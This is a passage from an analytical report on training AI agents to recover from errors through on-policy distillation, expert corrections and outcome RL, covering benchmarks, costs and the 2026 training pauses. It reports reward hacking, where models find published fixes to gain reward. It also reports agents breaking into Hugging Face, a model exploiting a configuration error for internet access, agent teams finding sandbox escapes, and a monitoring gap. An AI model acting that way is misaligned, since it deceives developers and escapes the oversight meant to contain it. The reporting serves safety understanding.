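$$w_t=\log\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the weight is −3.9 when the teacher gives it 0.01 and +0.6 when the teacher gives it 0.9. The average of these weights over the student's own tokens is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so training reduces the divergence that Li and colleagues used to measure drift. Grading takes little compute because the teacher only scores the student's text and doesn't generate any. Training can also use unfinished attempts, because the weights don't depend on the result.

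In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher model penalizes the phrases that begin this wrong approach by giving them low probabilities. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from the text before it. These penalties locate the mistake much more precisely than a single score for the whole answer would.

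The teacher may not train the student to recover from mistakes, because it grades each token given everything the student has written so far. If a software agent wrongly writes at turn 5 that the fault is in the date parser, the teacher may give a high grade to an edit to the date parser at turn 6. Training then reinforces the mistake. The student learns to correct it only if the teacher would do so given the same history.

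On-policy distillation is very efficient on single-answer mathematics questions. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team, which started with a model scoring 55.0 percent on AIME'24, a set of competition problems. Outcome RL raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU-hours. In Thinking Machines Lab's own experiment, distillation raised the score from 60 to 70 percent with 9 to 30 times less computation than the lab estimated further fine-tuning would need.

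A higher-scoring teacher isn't always useful. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher and student need compatible thinking patterns and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't encountered in training. Within one model family, teachers with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters were indistinguishable from the student's perspective.

### Distillation over many turns

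An agent's mistakes change what the environment returns, so later histories can become unfamiliar to the teacher as well. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* using the teacher's *perplexity*, which is high when the teacher assigns low probability to the student's tokens. Perplexity rose with each turn of the task. It fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200, so longer training didn't remove the problem.

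Two other papers report an apparently opposite trend. *ATOD* (2026) finds that the gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities is larger in early turns than in late ones. In *State-OPD* (2026), reverse KL divergence also falls as the task goes on, but it rises when the researchers hide the student's earlier reasoning from the teacher. The teacher's predictions apparently get closer to the student's in late turns because they are partly based on the student's own account of the task.

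The teacher's perplexity on the student's tokens can rise while the reverse KL divergence between the two models falls. Perplexity depends on the cross-entropy, which equals that divergence plus the student's entropy, so it rises if the student's entropy increases in late turns by more than the divergence falls. A small divergence late in an attempt isn't good evidence that the student is acting well.

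One proposed remedy, from *SAGE-OPD* (2026), is to apply the teacher's signal selectively, because early errors make later supervision less dependable. Li, Zheng and colleagues let the teacher write some of the turns, as in DAgger. The teacher's share falls smoothly from every turn at the start of training to none in the last fifth. They tested this on simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, with students of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The success rate was on average 25.5 percent higher, in relative terms, than with plain on-policy distillation. The smallest students, which make the most early mistakes, gained the most.

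### Four methods on one benchmark

Li and colleagues compared all four methods on software repair, using the same two student models and the same agent software. In their main method, a random draw decides whether the teacher or the student takes each turn, and the teacher supplies the training label either way. The teacher took every turn in the first of five rounds, 80 percent in the second, and at least 60 percent in the rest. The data therefore always contained more of the teacher's behavior than in standard DAgger, where the expert's share shrinks toward zero. In a second version, the student takes up to 40 turns and the teacher then finishes the task, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' method.

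The table gives success rates on the 466 tasks of SWE-bench Verified that the researchers could run.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Outcome RL | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

For the smaller student, mixed turns beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 percentage points, or 18 tasks. Sampling error on each figure is about two points, so the difference could partly be chance, but the methods ranked in the same order at both student sizes. The methods also used different amounts of data, with 684 successful transcripts for fine-tuning and 512 attempts in each of five rounds for mixed turns. When Li and colleagues matched the number of training samples, fine-tuning peaked at 20 percent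 on a subset of 100 tasks and mixed turns reached 26 percent.

Much of the smaller student's improvement came from learning to finish its attempts. Before training, it submitted a repair in only 52 percent of attempts, and about 21 percent of those repairs were correct. Fine-tuning raised the submission rate to 98 percent, but only about 23 percent of the submitted repairs were correct. With mixed turns, 28 percent of submitted repairs were correct. The untrained model may have submitted mainly on easier tasks, so these shares aren't perfectly comparable, but they suggest that corrections improved the quality of the repairs more than fine-tuning did.

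Li and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the failures. Among attempts that ended without a submission, on-policy distillation had the highest share of repetitive loops, at 44 percent, compared with 23 percent for mixed turns. But each of these methods had only about seven to ten such attempts, too few to support a conclusion about loops.

Outcome RL barely changed the student model at either size, and the smaller one still submitted a repair in only 53 percent of attempts afterward.

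### How many attempts a group needs

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that outcome RL often does badly because developers give the policy too few attempts at each task. Like Li and colleagues, they use GRPO, which subtracts the average score of n attempts at the same task from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If all n attempts fail, or all succeed, the policy learns nothing from the task.

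Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that all n succeed is pⁿ, and the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A group with both outcomes therefore occurs with probability:

$$P_{\text{mixed}}=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

When a policy solves a task 5 percent of the time, the probability that a group of attempts includes both successes and failures is 34 percent for groups of 8 and 81 percent for groups of 32. The probabilities are the same for a task the policy solves 95 percent of the time, so that task is just as uninformative. As training goes on, easy tasks stop providing a signal and hard ones become more important.

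Even when a small group is mixed, with both successes and failures, the signal it gives is noisy. A single success among n attempts gets a weight of √(n − 1), and each failure gets −1/√(n − 1). In a group of 8, these weights are +2.6 and −0.4, so the one lucky attempt dominates the update. At a 5 percent success rate, 83 percent of mixed groups of 8 contain only one success, compared with 40 percent of mixed groups of 32.

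The chance that every attempt fails is the same for four groups of 8 as for one group of 32, since (0.95⁸)⁴ = 0.95³², so the formula doesn't show that one large group is better than several small ones. If a developer returns to the same task four times with groups of 8, the policy gets at least one success to learn from about as often as it would with a single group of 32. The larger group still gives a better estimate of the average score, but the question is largely how many attempts the developer can run.

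### A large gain on AppWorld

Pu and colleagues tested their approach on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated applications for about 100 simulated users. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 90 tasks, using groups of 32 attempts at the same task. Each attempt was scored as pass or fail, and the model received no demonstrations of these tasks.

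Training raised the average success rate on 168 new tasks from 22.8 to 79.5 percent, with the same limits of 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens before and after. Doubling the turn limit and nearly doubling the token limit, without further training, raised the trained model's rate to 83.2 percent. The larger limits raised the untrained model's rate only to 32.4 percent, so most of the gain came from training.

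The method is also meant to keep the policy's behavior varied as it practices the same 90 tasks repeatedly. A small penalty grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from the original model's. Each batch of attempts is used for only one update, and then the policy makes new attempts. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time and retrained.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
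| None (full method) | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7% |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | 74.1% |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5% |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% |

Earlier researchers had found the hardest tasks harmful and left them out. Here, removing them lowered performance by six points, which fits the argument that hard tasks still provide a signal after easy ones stop providing one. Giving partial credit didn't help.

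How training averages the loss affects how well an agent learns to recover from mistakes. Suppose one successful attempt takes 5,000 tokens and another takes 20,000 because the agent made a mistake and repaired it. If training first averages over each attempt's tokens, a token in the longer attempt counts a quarter as much as one in the shorter attempt. A 500-token repair then gets 2.5 percent of its attempt's weight. Pooling all tokens in the batch gives each token equal weight, so the policy learns more from the repair. Dividing by length also weakens the penalty on each token of a long failure, such as an agent stuck in a loop.

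Each row of the table comes from one training run. Pu and colleagues estimate that the evaluation alone has an error of about half a point, but they don't know how much results would vary between training runs. The run with groups of 8 also used a quarter as many attempts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of group size. Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal computation the most important missing check. The run with two updates per batch changed several things, including the number of updates and how noisy each one was.

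### Why the results differ

Pu and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on software repair, raising its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3 to 47.9 percent. In contrast, Li and colleagues' training with outcome RL gained less than one point at either model size.

Group size is unlikely to explain this difference. Li and colleagues used groups of 8, but the AppWorld model still gained 40 points with groups of that size. Li and colleagues also trained on 293 moderately difficult tasks, chosen because groups of attempts at them tend to include both successes and failures.

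The total number of attempts differed far more. Three passes over 293 tasks, with 8 attempts per task in each pass, come to about 7,000. Pu and colleagues ran 260 steps of 64 tasks each, with 16 attempts per task, or about 266,000. Even the reduced AppWorld run used about 65,000.

The models and rewards also differed. The 9-billion-parameter model started at 31.3 percent, so it had more successes to learn from. Its reward included a 0.2 penalty for attempts that crashed, timed out or produced no usable repair. The model could therefore learn to submit something even from a group with no successes, and the ability to submit something was a large part of what the 4-billion-parameter student lacked.

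The reliability of the training environment may matter as much as the algorithm. Server errors in Pu and colleagues' AppWorld setup silently corrupted attempts, so runs stopped improving at about 47 percent. After they stabilized the servers, comparable methods reached 73 to 74 percent. A weak result from outcome RL may therefore come from faulty software around the model.

The studies are more consistent about the resources each method needs. Li and colleagues got a large improvement from corrections on about 2,600 attempts using four GPUs, but this depended on a stronger model that could label every turn. Pu and colleagues needed no teacher during training, but their AppWorld run alone took about 2,700 GPU-hours. Determining which method works better would require training the same model on the same tasks with equal computation, including the teacher's. Success rates also don't show how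 much each agent improved at recovering from errors. A test that inserts errors, like the one Zhao proposes, could measure this.

Most of these comparisons rely on SWE-bench Verified, which has known flaws. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, out of the benchmark's 500, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4 percent of those 138 had tests that reject correct repairs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

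These flaws matter more for judging how good a model is than for comparing two ways of training it, because both versions face the same faulty tests. Pu and colleagues excluded every repository in the benchmark from their own training data, but they couldn't remove what the original model had already seen. The AppWorld results don't depend on this benchmark, but they also cover only tasks that software can check automatically.

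### Learning to correct one's own errors

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) studied a simple form of recovery in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. A model answered a mathematics problem, then tried again without being told whether its first answer was right. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6 percent right on the first try and 41.4 percent on the second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

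Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections helped only a little. A model trained with one such method scored 52.4 percent on its first try and 54.2 percent on its second. One cause the researchers identified was that the examples corrected mistakes from an earlier version of the model. Training changed which mistakes the model made, so the recorded corrections no longer matched them. This is covariate shift, with the first answer as part of the state. The other cause was that the model tended to learn the easier habit of giving its best answer first and then hardly changing it.

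SCoRe uses outcome RL on the model's own pairs of first and second answers. The first stage rewards correct second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the second score minus the first. Without this bonus, a model that answers correctly and repeats itself would receive as much reward as one that corrects an error. SCoRe reached 60.0 percent on the first answer and 64.4 percent on the second. This improvement was modest, but the model no longer made its answers worse by reconsidering them.

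A written correction teaches a model how someone repaired a particular mistake, while a model trained on its own attempts keeps encountering the mistakes it currently makes. On-policy expert corrections fall between these two methods because the expert writes repairs for the model's own mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues warn that these data also become outdated as the model changes, and suggest collecting new corrections during training.

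*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that a model trained by outcome RL without prior fine-tuning on demonstrations began to recheck and revise its own reasoning, although it received no special reward for doing so. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the base model already showed such behavior before RL. Outcome training may therefore have made an existing behavior more common instead of creating it.

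### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this argument about reasoning in general in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after outcome RL by whether at least one of k attempts solved a problem, a measure called pass@k. For a single problem with success probability p:

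$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After RL, it solves the first problem 95 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt per problem has risen from 26 to 47.5 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

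Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve. But they concluded that distillation from a stronger teacher could add new patterns of reasoning.

One reply is that the RL runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed in every attempt. The benefit depended on the task and was smaller where the original model was already good. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues object that the measure counts right answers reached through wrong reasoning, which a model can produce if it has enough attempts. When they counted only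 answers with correct reasoning, the RL-trained model still did better than the original. Lucky guesses are probably less of a problem in software repair, where an agent has to produce working code.

Pu and colleagues offer AppWorld as a counterexample. Their trained agent solved 86.9 percent of the tasks in one run, while the original model solved only 58.9 percent even when given four attempts at each. Four attempts are very few for testing what the original model can solve. A task that it solves 2 percent of the time has only an 8 percent chance of being solved in four attempts, but a 99 percent chance in 256. The result shows that training helped far more than three extra attempts would, but not that the solutions were out of the original model's reach.

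On long tasks, the difference between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an existing one matters much less in practice. Suppose a task requires ten recoveries and the original model manages each with probability 0.2. It completes the whole task about once in ten million attempts. If outcome RL raises the probability of each recovery to 0.91, the model completes the task 39 percent of the time. The original model was already capable of each recovery, but no realistic number of attempts would have shown that it could do the whole task.

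The choice between corrections and outcomes matters more when the model initially has almost no chance of producing a necessary step. Outcome RL then has no success to reinforce, and on-policy distillation can't raise the probability of a token that never appears in the student's attempts. Thinking Machines Lab therefore recommends fine-tuning first, to make new tokens possible, and then distilling. Corrections can supply the missing step directly if the expert knows it.

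## The economic case for outcome training, premise by premise

Either corrections or outcomes can teach an agent to recover from its mistakes, and experiments haven't shown that one is always better. An economic argument nevertheless predicts which of the two competing developers will use:

1. Agents that finish longer tasks without supervision are worth more to customers.
2. Copying demonstrations doesn't make agents reliable enough at that length.
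3. Outcome training supplies the missing ability to recover more cheaply than the alternatives do.
4. Enough valuable work has results that someone can check.

Therefore, developers competing for this work will train on outcomes.

Understanding AI tells the recent history of agents in much the same way. In April 2023, two programs called BabyAGI and AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop to try to complete long projects. GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of tasks, but it would make a small early mistake, fail to correct it and become increasingly confused. By the end of the year, most users had given up on both programs. In early 2024, the software company StackBlitz tried to build an agent that writes whole applications, but found that the available models weren't accurate enough. It tried again with the models of mid-2024, and the product worked. At about the same time, AI companies were moving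 more of their training budgets from pretraining to later stages, including reinforcement learning. The timing fits the argument, but the models also improved in other ways that year.

### What a longer task is worth

A person who hands a task to an agent still has to describe it and check the result. Let c be the time this takes, t the time the person would need to do the task alone, and p the agent's chance of success. If the person does the task after every failure, the agent saves this share of the work:

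$$p-\frac{c}{t}$$

Suppose c is 15 minutes. An agent that always completes half-hour tasks saves 50 percent of the work. An agent that completes half of its eight-hour tasks saves 47 percent, and if it completes 90 percent of them, it saves 87 percent. Longer tasks are therefore worth much more only if the agent is also reliable. In practice the advantage is smaller, because it takes longer to check a day's work than half an hour's.

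Anthropic's sales show strong demand for agents. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) summarizes the company's prospectus, which reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The number of customers that brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in a year. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) credits the company's early focus on training its models for coding.

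These figures don't measure how much customers pay for length. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from per-token charges, so an agent that spends an hour on a bug without making progress brings in more than one that fixes it in five minutes. Growth has also slowed. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), quarterly revenue went from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then, by media reports, to $16.8 billion. The article raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is nearing saturation.

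Customers and developers also use agents for long tasks well before the agents can work alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI measured agents in its own research, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI evidently found the agents useful anyway, but every intervention adds to c, so the company would gain from agents that needed fewer.

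### How far copying goes

The premise about copying is too strong. Song and colleagues' software agent improved mostly through fine-tuning, and outcome RL added little. But the agent learned from successful transcripts of stronger models. If those models had learned to recover through outcome training, the agent benefited from that training indirectly.

Customers also bring tasks that differ from the ones in training. Understanding AI describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as ways to teach models to solve new problems. Fine-tuned models usually improved faster on problems like those in training, but they got worse on less similar problems as training continued. Models trained with reinforcement learning did almost as well on the less similar problems as on the familiar ones.

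Copying therefore fails most clearly when the demonstrations contain few recoveries or when the work changes. A developer can fix the first problem by buying better demonstrations, if someone can produce them.

### The missing teacher

A smaller developer can get those demonstrations from a stronger model. The stronger model can take over the student model's failed attempts or grade its tokens, and it can do this thousands of times a day. The company with the strongest model has no stronger one to use this way, but it can hire human experts or let its model learn from results.

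Barber and Denain, in an article for Epoch AI, interviewed or corresponded with 18 people who build or use RL environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, with tasks and a program that grades the attempts. The founder of one company that sells environments told them that trailing labs tend to be more interested in supervised fine-tuning than in RL. We would expect this from the missing-teacher argument, but the founder gave a different reason. He or she said it was because large RL systems are hard to build, while adding examples to a fine-tuning dataset is easy.

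The asymmetry also exists inside a single company, because a leading developer can use its best model to teach its other models but has no stronger model to teach that one. Understanding AI relays a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to produce training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it.

Even the best model can learn from improved versions of its own work. A developer can use outcomes to select the model's successful attempts and train it to copy them, as Golubev and colleagues did. If a correct solution is already known, the developer could also show it to one copy of the model and have that copy correct another's attempts. Barber and Denain report that developers reuse successful RL attempts as examples for supervised training, so a developer's spending on "supervised" training can include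 training that depends on outcomes.

### Experts and environments

Human experts are expensive, and their rates are rising. According to Labelbox figures cited by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency and technology news site, about 20 percent of the contractors Labelbox supplies to AI developers earn more than $90 an hour, and nearly 10 percent earn more than $120. ForkLog expects rates for top experts to reach $150 to $250. Some of these experts record demonstrations of how to use a tool.

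Environments are also expensive. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible for very complex software work. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like the messaging service Slack. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much. Mechanize, a startup that sells environments, estimates that developers then spend about $2,400 on computation for each task. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in showing that cheap ones waste computation.

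At the top of the usual range, a task costs $4,400 including computation. The same money pays an expert at $120 an hour for about 37 hours, which is enough for 37 corrections if the expert needs an hour to find each mistake in a long transcript and carry out the repair. We can't tell from these prices which purchase would teach an agent more. The cost of a demonstration rises with every hour the expert works. Recorded corrections of an old model's mistakes also lose value as the model changes, whereas a developer can reuse an environment when the next model makes new mistakes.

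Environments also lose their usefulness over time. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. Tasks also have to start out hard but not impossible, and several buyers wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. Each improvement in the model therefore creates demand for harder tasks.

The reported spending is large, but small next to spending on computation. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. Neither figure is a confirmed expense, and OpenAI's combines experts and environments, whose costs we would like to compare. For computation, Barber and Denain give a projection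 of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026.

Startups and data companies have moved into the market for environments. *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* (Palazzolo) reports that investors valued Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel, at $750 million. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Mechanize offered engineers up to $500,000 a year and that Surge, a data-labeling company with $1.2 billion in revenue the year before, was adapting to the demand for environments.

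Some of this money probably replaces older spending on human data. SemiAnalysis puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the labs' largest data contractors, at more than $1.4 billion. Buyers also use environments for benchmarks and for producing examples to copy, not only for RL, and the companies that build them often don't know which use a buyer has in mind. One startup employee estimated that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

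### One bit per attempt

The strongest reason to doubt that outcome training is cheap concerns how little an outcome reveals. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average this much information:

$$I(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The information from a pass-or-fail result peaks at one bit, when the success rate p is 0.5. It falls to 0.29 bits at a 5 percent success rate and 0.08 bits at 99 percent, because the result is rarely a surprise. The length of the attempt doesn't affect this amount, so the result of a ten-hour attempt has the same one-bit limit as that of a ten-second attempt.

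Ord compares this with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Each token of human text supplies at most 16 bits, and about 3 bits once the model has learned to predict most of it. A model used more than 10,000 tokens on each reasoning problem of the kind used in early 2025, so a pass-or-fail score gave it less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour or two takes a model about a million tokens per attempt. Each attempt supplies at most one bit, compared with about three million bits from the same amount of pretraining text. He quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman's point that an agent learning from month-long projects would get one bit a month.

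Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Much of the information in pretraining text has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

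In outcome RL, the score only has to identify the right action, because the model has already produced it. Picking the best of 1,000 strategies a model already tries takes only about ten bits. Pu and colleagues' full AppWorld run used roughly 260,000 pass-or-fail attempts, which together carried at most 32 kilobytes of information, and the agent's success rate more than tripled. Giving partial credit didn't help. The information limit would matter far more if the model had to learn facts or skills it had never shown.

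Ord suspects that RL will lead to a loss of breadth. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, whereas RL improves models in the subjects for which developers build tasks. He recalls that training a DeepMind agent on one Atari game usually interfered with its learning of another. This can be true even though RL coped better with unfamiliar problems in the comparison, because a problem can be unlike the training data and still belong to the same field. If Ord is right, developers will have to buy new environments for each kind of work, which would make outcome training more expensive across the economy.

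Ord also questions the returns to scale. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published benchmark results to estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times as much RL computation to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation when the model answers. Such increases were feasible at first because developers started with very little RL computation, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Most further gains would then come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for with each use.

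Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. According to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026), Anthropic makes a similar claim in its prospectus, that customers' cost per task is 40 percent lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. This claim concerns the price of using a model and does not show how much RL contributed to the reduction or how much the RL cost.

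### Other ways to buy reliability

Software around the model can make up for some of its mistakes. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time, and a program runs the tests and restarts the agent after each failure, up to four attempts in all. If the attempts are independent, the success rate rises to 94 percent, with an average of fewer than two attempts.

In practice, repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. In METR's data, they usually all had the same result, so an agent that fails once will usually fail again. On AppWorld, the original model solved 58.9 percent of the tasks when given four attempts at each, while the trained model averaged 79.5 percent with a single attempt. BabyAGI and AutoGPT also show that running a model in a loop helps little if the model can't recover from its errors. Starting over also doesn't help if the agent has already sent the wrong email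 to a customer.

A developer pays for retries on every task but for training only once. If a training run costs $10 million and saves one $2 retry per task, it pays for itself after five million tasks. A company with few users might sensibly choose retries, while the largest developers handle enough tasks to prefer training. The two also work well together, because the tests that trigger a retry can also score attempts during training.

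Feedback on individual steps would address the one-bit problem directly. Barber and Denain found growing interest in environments that let researchers inspect an attempt and change it partway through. However, this again requires paying an expert by the hour. A stronger model could do the work more cheaply, but only if the developer has one.

Demonstrations remain attractive where good examples are easier to produce than a good grader. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that fine-tuning had been growing for tasks that mix reasoning with tool use. A developer can train on a single good example, while RL needs several attempts with different outcomes. These alternatives limit how much outcome training a developer needs for a given product, but an agent that makes fewer fatal errors before the retries begin still has an advantage.

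### Work that someone can check

Reinforcement learning for reasoning began with mathematics and code because software can check the results. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected reinforcement learning to expand next into office work, such as filing an expense report, updating a customer's record or building a spreadsheet table. A grading program can compare the finished spreadsheet with a correct one. The founder of one environment company said that labs look for work that is valuable and quantifiable, and that office work is both.

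Work can pass a check without being good. Many repairs can pass the same unit tests, and an experienced engineer would prefer some because they make the program easier to maintain. Copies of office software can be so full of bugs that practice on them is useless. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many such environments were in circulation.

When work has no simple test, developers score it by judgment. OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers and trained a model to predict their preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic extended this with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Understanding AI explains that this works because it is often easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. These methods allow developers to score legal briefs and poems, but they reward what the judge approves of, which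 may differ from what succeeds.

Some results arrive too late to train on. A flaw in a contract may surface only when the parties go to court two years later, and a company can't run a quarter-long marketing plan 260,000 times. A developer can have the contract graded today instead, but it must either pay for expert work again by hiring a lawyer or use a model and accept its grading errors. Two competent lawyers may also disagree on the grade.

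Rijo reports from Anthropic's prospectus that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month on average. This suggests that most of them aren't yet handing over days of work at a time. The agents may be too unreliable outside coding, or office workers may not have adopted them yet.

Even checkable work needs a check that a model can't get around. A model given a software bug may look up the published fix, or find it among later changes stored in the same repository, and receive full reward without solving the problem itself. This is called *reward hacking*, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." Making an environment resistant takes many rounds of testing, and preventing reward hacking remained a top priority even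 though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

This work makes outcome training more expensive. Demonstrations don't have the same cost, because a recording doesn't need to be protected from the model that copies it. Several interviewees also described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks, so a shortage of dependable checks may limit outcome training before a shortage of money does.

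### The training pauses of 2026

The argument's conclusion already describes what leading developers do. OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and other labs followed with a wider range of tasks. Competition adds to the pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", meaning that its models help build their successors. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training.

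In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it needed the time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. It also had early evidence that an upcoming model might cross its critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Smaller-scale training, other research and work on products continued, OpenAI said. It later reported in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until August 28.

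OpenAI said the new safeguards came at "great cost". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computation used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay may have cost more. Two weeks of a $19 billion annual computing budget is about $730 million, although the pause affected only part of that and OpenAI could use the idle machines for other work.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of ad hoc decisions by each company.

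OpenAI stopped again on September 20, this time suspending training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several ways out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company repaired these weaknesses and resumed RL training on October 1. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI now blocks internet access during this training. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, separately found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified this.

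Both of OpenAI's RL pauses followed security incidents and lasted two weeks or less. OpenAI used them to make outcome training safer to run, then resumed it. The pauses show that a leading developer in a close race can tolerate a short stop. They also reveal a cost that the economic argument leaves out. A model that learns from its own attempts has to act during training, so the developer must pay to contain and monitor the model before there is a product to sell.

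Anthropic's next delay affected a different stage of training, pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a November 30 announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

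Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses at OpenAI. Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion from new shareholders, and a month earlier thezvi had read its prospectus as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. The delay is weaker evidence about outcome training, because pretraining is imitation. It postpones the model to which Anthropic would later apply RL, but the company can continue RL on the models it already has.

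Amodei doesn't expect such restraint to spread on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" and proposes a law to govern every company's pace of development. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass people (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues meanwhile, and Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

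## What learned recovery implies for AI risk

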